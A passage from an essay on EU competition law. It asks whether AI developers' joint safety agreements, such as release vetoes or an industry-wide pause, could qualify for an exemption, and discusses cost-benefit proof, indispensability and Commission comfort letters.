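The producers also argued that they would invest in offshore wind only if the closures went ahead. ACM answered that the benefits must follow directly from the agreement. When the producers objected to its assumptions about fuel prices and pollution values, ACM replied that the uncertainty could weaken their case as well as strengthen it. It added that they could not claim the benefit of the doubt because they had to prove their case.

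Critics accused ACM of ignoring most of the benefits to society. Don, who was on ACM's board, replied in *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market* that ACM had judged only whether electricity buyers received enough in return for higher prices, not whether the closures were socially desirable. Weighing buyers' losses against other people's gains is a political decision, which a government can make through legislation.

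### How to value a small chance of a very large harm

ACM valued fine particles by their effect on health and life expectancy, so avoided deaths can count as a benefit. But ACM could estimate fairly well how much pollution the plants would emit, whereas a consortium would have to value avoiding a disaster that will probably not happen in any given year, even without the agreement.

The required "sufficient degree of probability" does not rule this out, because it applies to the claim that the agreement reduces the risk, and the risk itself can be small. Seat belts save lives, for example, even though one will probably make no difference on any given drive. The developers must therefore show that their agreement probably lowers the chance of a disaster, and by roughly how much.

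An example with invented figures shows how sensitive the result is to that estimate. Suppose that 100 million people in the EU use the leading models, and that a new model could help someone start an epidemic that would kill 1% of these users. Economists often put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death. At €4 million per life, the loss among users alone would be €4 trillion. If blocking the model for three months would cost users €400 million in benefits, the block is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of the epidemic by more than 1 in 10,000. The expected benefit is €4 billion, ten times the cost, if the block lowers that chance by 1 in 1,000, but only €40 million, a tenth of the cost, if it lowers it by 1 in 100,000.

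The developers would have to defend one of these figures with very little past experience to draw on. Under the guidelines, if there are no data for a calculation, they can rely on other evidence that shows a clear and more than marginal benefit to consumers. Reports by public authorities and recognised academic bodies carry particular weight. But *Superleague*, which came later and binds national courts, requires quantifiable gains. The safest approach would be to publish a range of independent estimates and show that even the lowest exceeds the cost. If only the highest does, ACM's treatment of uncertainty suggests that the agreement would fail.

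This puts private developers at a disadvantage compared with regulators. Under the precautionary principle, EU authorities may restrict a product before science has settled how dangerous it is. Developers who claim the exemption have to prove the benefits of their restriction, so the scientific doubt that would allow the Commission to act counts against them.

### A vote on each release

Under design 4, members vote on whether a competitor may release its model. The efficiency gain is easiest to show if the vote leads the competitor to repair the model, because customers then get a better product, as they did with washing machines. If the model is never released, the only gain is the avoided harm, and the agreement looks more like the coal plan. Claims that the veto would also preserve public trust in AI or free up money for safety research are probably too indirect, like the promised wind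 farms.

Whether users receive a fair share depends on what they lose as well as on the risk. Most people who use a chatbot to write emails would hardly notice if one model came three months late, but a laboratory that needed the model to design vaccines might lose a lot. The Court requires a benefit for each group of users. Giving vetted researchers access during the delay would largely solve this problem.

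The vote will probably fail the indispensability condition because an independent laboratory could decide instead, which is also why it fails the necessity condition of the Wouters exception. According to the European Commission's guidelines, an agreement also cannot be indispensable to ensure compliance with a duty that the law already places on each company individually. The developers therefore cannot justify the vote as a way of carrying out their duty to reduce risks under the AI Act. They could argue that they are pursuing a substantially higher standard than the law requires, or reaching the legal standard faster or more cheaply, but they would still have to explain why that requires a vote.

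The vote could also fail the last condition. The Court thought that FIFA and UEFA's power over new competitions could prevent all competition because no criteria limited it. If the members of a consortium together supplied most of the market and could block any release for any reason, a court could easily conclude the same about their vote.

### A joint pause

Under design 5, the developers stop work on all models above a certain level of capability. This costs users much more than blocking one model. If a pause deprived the 100 million users of €20 billion in benefits over a year, it would have to lower the chance of the same epidemic by more than 1 in 200 to outweigh that loss. This is fifty times the reduction needed to justify the three-month block. The developers might reach that figure by counting other dangers, such as loss of control over a model, but these are even harder to estimate.

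A pause also delays technical progress, which the first condition is meant to promote. The developers could reply that making models safer is also technical progress, and that a pause gives safety researchers time to catch up. This argument is reasonable if they commit to specific research during the pause, with results that outsiders can check. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether the pause had produced anything.

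An opponent would argue that the pause is not indispensable because the developers could block only the models that fail a safety test. The developers have a good answer if no existing test can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, because a selective block would then not work. But if they claim that nobody can measure a model's danger, it would be difficult for them to prove that the pause brings quantifiable gains. They would need evidence about the whole class of models, such as a pattern of serious incidents that grew worse as models became more capable.

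The participation of every leading developer would not by itself rule out an exemption. The agreement in *CECED* covered 95% of the market, and under the Commission's guidelines an agreement across a whole industry can be acceptable if the parties still compete vigorously on at least one important factor, such as price. A temporary loss of competition can also be acceptable if it does not affect competition afterwards. During a pause, developers could still compete on the price and reliability of existing models. But each generation of models builds on the last, so a long pause would affect competition after it ended, and an open-ended pause would leave no later period in which to assess competition.

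A short pause in response to a specific, well-documented danger could therefore qualify for the exemption, but an open-ended pause almost certainly could not, at least on the evidence developers are likely to have.

### What comfort companies can get in advance

The washing machine makers notified their agreement and received a formal exemption. The Commission also issued comfort letters at that time, according to ICC's *Comments on the revised EC Horizontal BERs and HGL* (2023). AI developers can get neither, but a 2022 notice lets them ask the Commission for informal guidance on novel or unresolved questions.

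The Commission issued its first letters under that notice in July 2025. One concerned a plan by APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk group, to buy electric container-handling vehicles jointly with other operators and set minimum technical specifications for them. The other concerned car makers that wanted to negotiate patent licences as a group. Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement* (2025) describes both projects as open and voluntary, and notes that they dealt with purchasing and negotiation. Neither project kept a product from customers, so the letters offer little guidance on how the Commission would treat a release veto.

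An AI safety agreement would raise novel questions, but the Commission does not answer hypothetical ones, so the developers would need a fairly complete draft. They would also have to apply early. APM Terminals made its request in December 2024, according to Industrial News' *European Commission issues guidance on joint purchasing and technical specifications*, and waited about seven months for guidance that applies for five years. A consortium could ask about its standing rules before adopting them, but guidance on a particular 90-day block would arrive long after the block had ended.

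A favourable letter would still leave some risk. The Commission relies mainly on the facts the applicant supplies, and its letter does not bind national courts, which could award damages to customers. Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements* adds that the Commission, unlike ACM, does not promise to refrain from fining companies whose plans it has informally approved.

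Neither of the 2025 letters concerned AI safety. It is harder to tell whether any developer has asked for one on AI safety, since a pending request might not be public. The authorities seem to lack detailed proposals. In September 2026, Law360 reported that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether they were a problem.

The EU legislature could offer firmer protection, as it has done for farming. Under Article 210a of the EU's regulation on agricultural markets, farmers and food companies may agree on sustainability standards stricter than the law requires. Mondaq's *New EU antitrust guidelines for food agri sustainability agreements* explains that the restrictions must be indispensable to the standard, but consumers need not receive a fair share of the benefit. Under a similar provision for AI safety, developers would not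 have to show that users gain more than they lose. They would still have to prove that no milder restriction could achieve the same level of safety.
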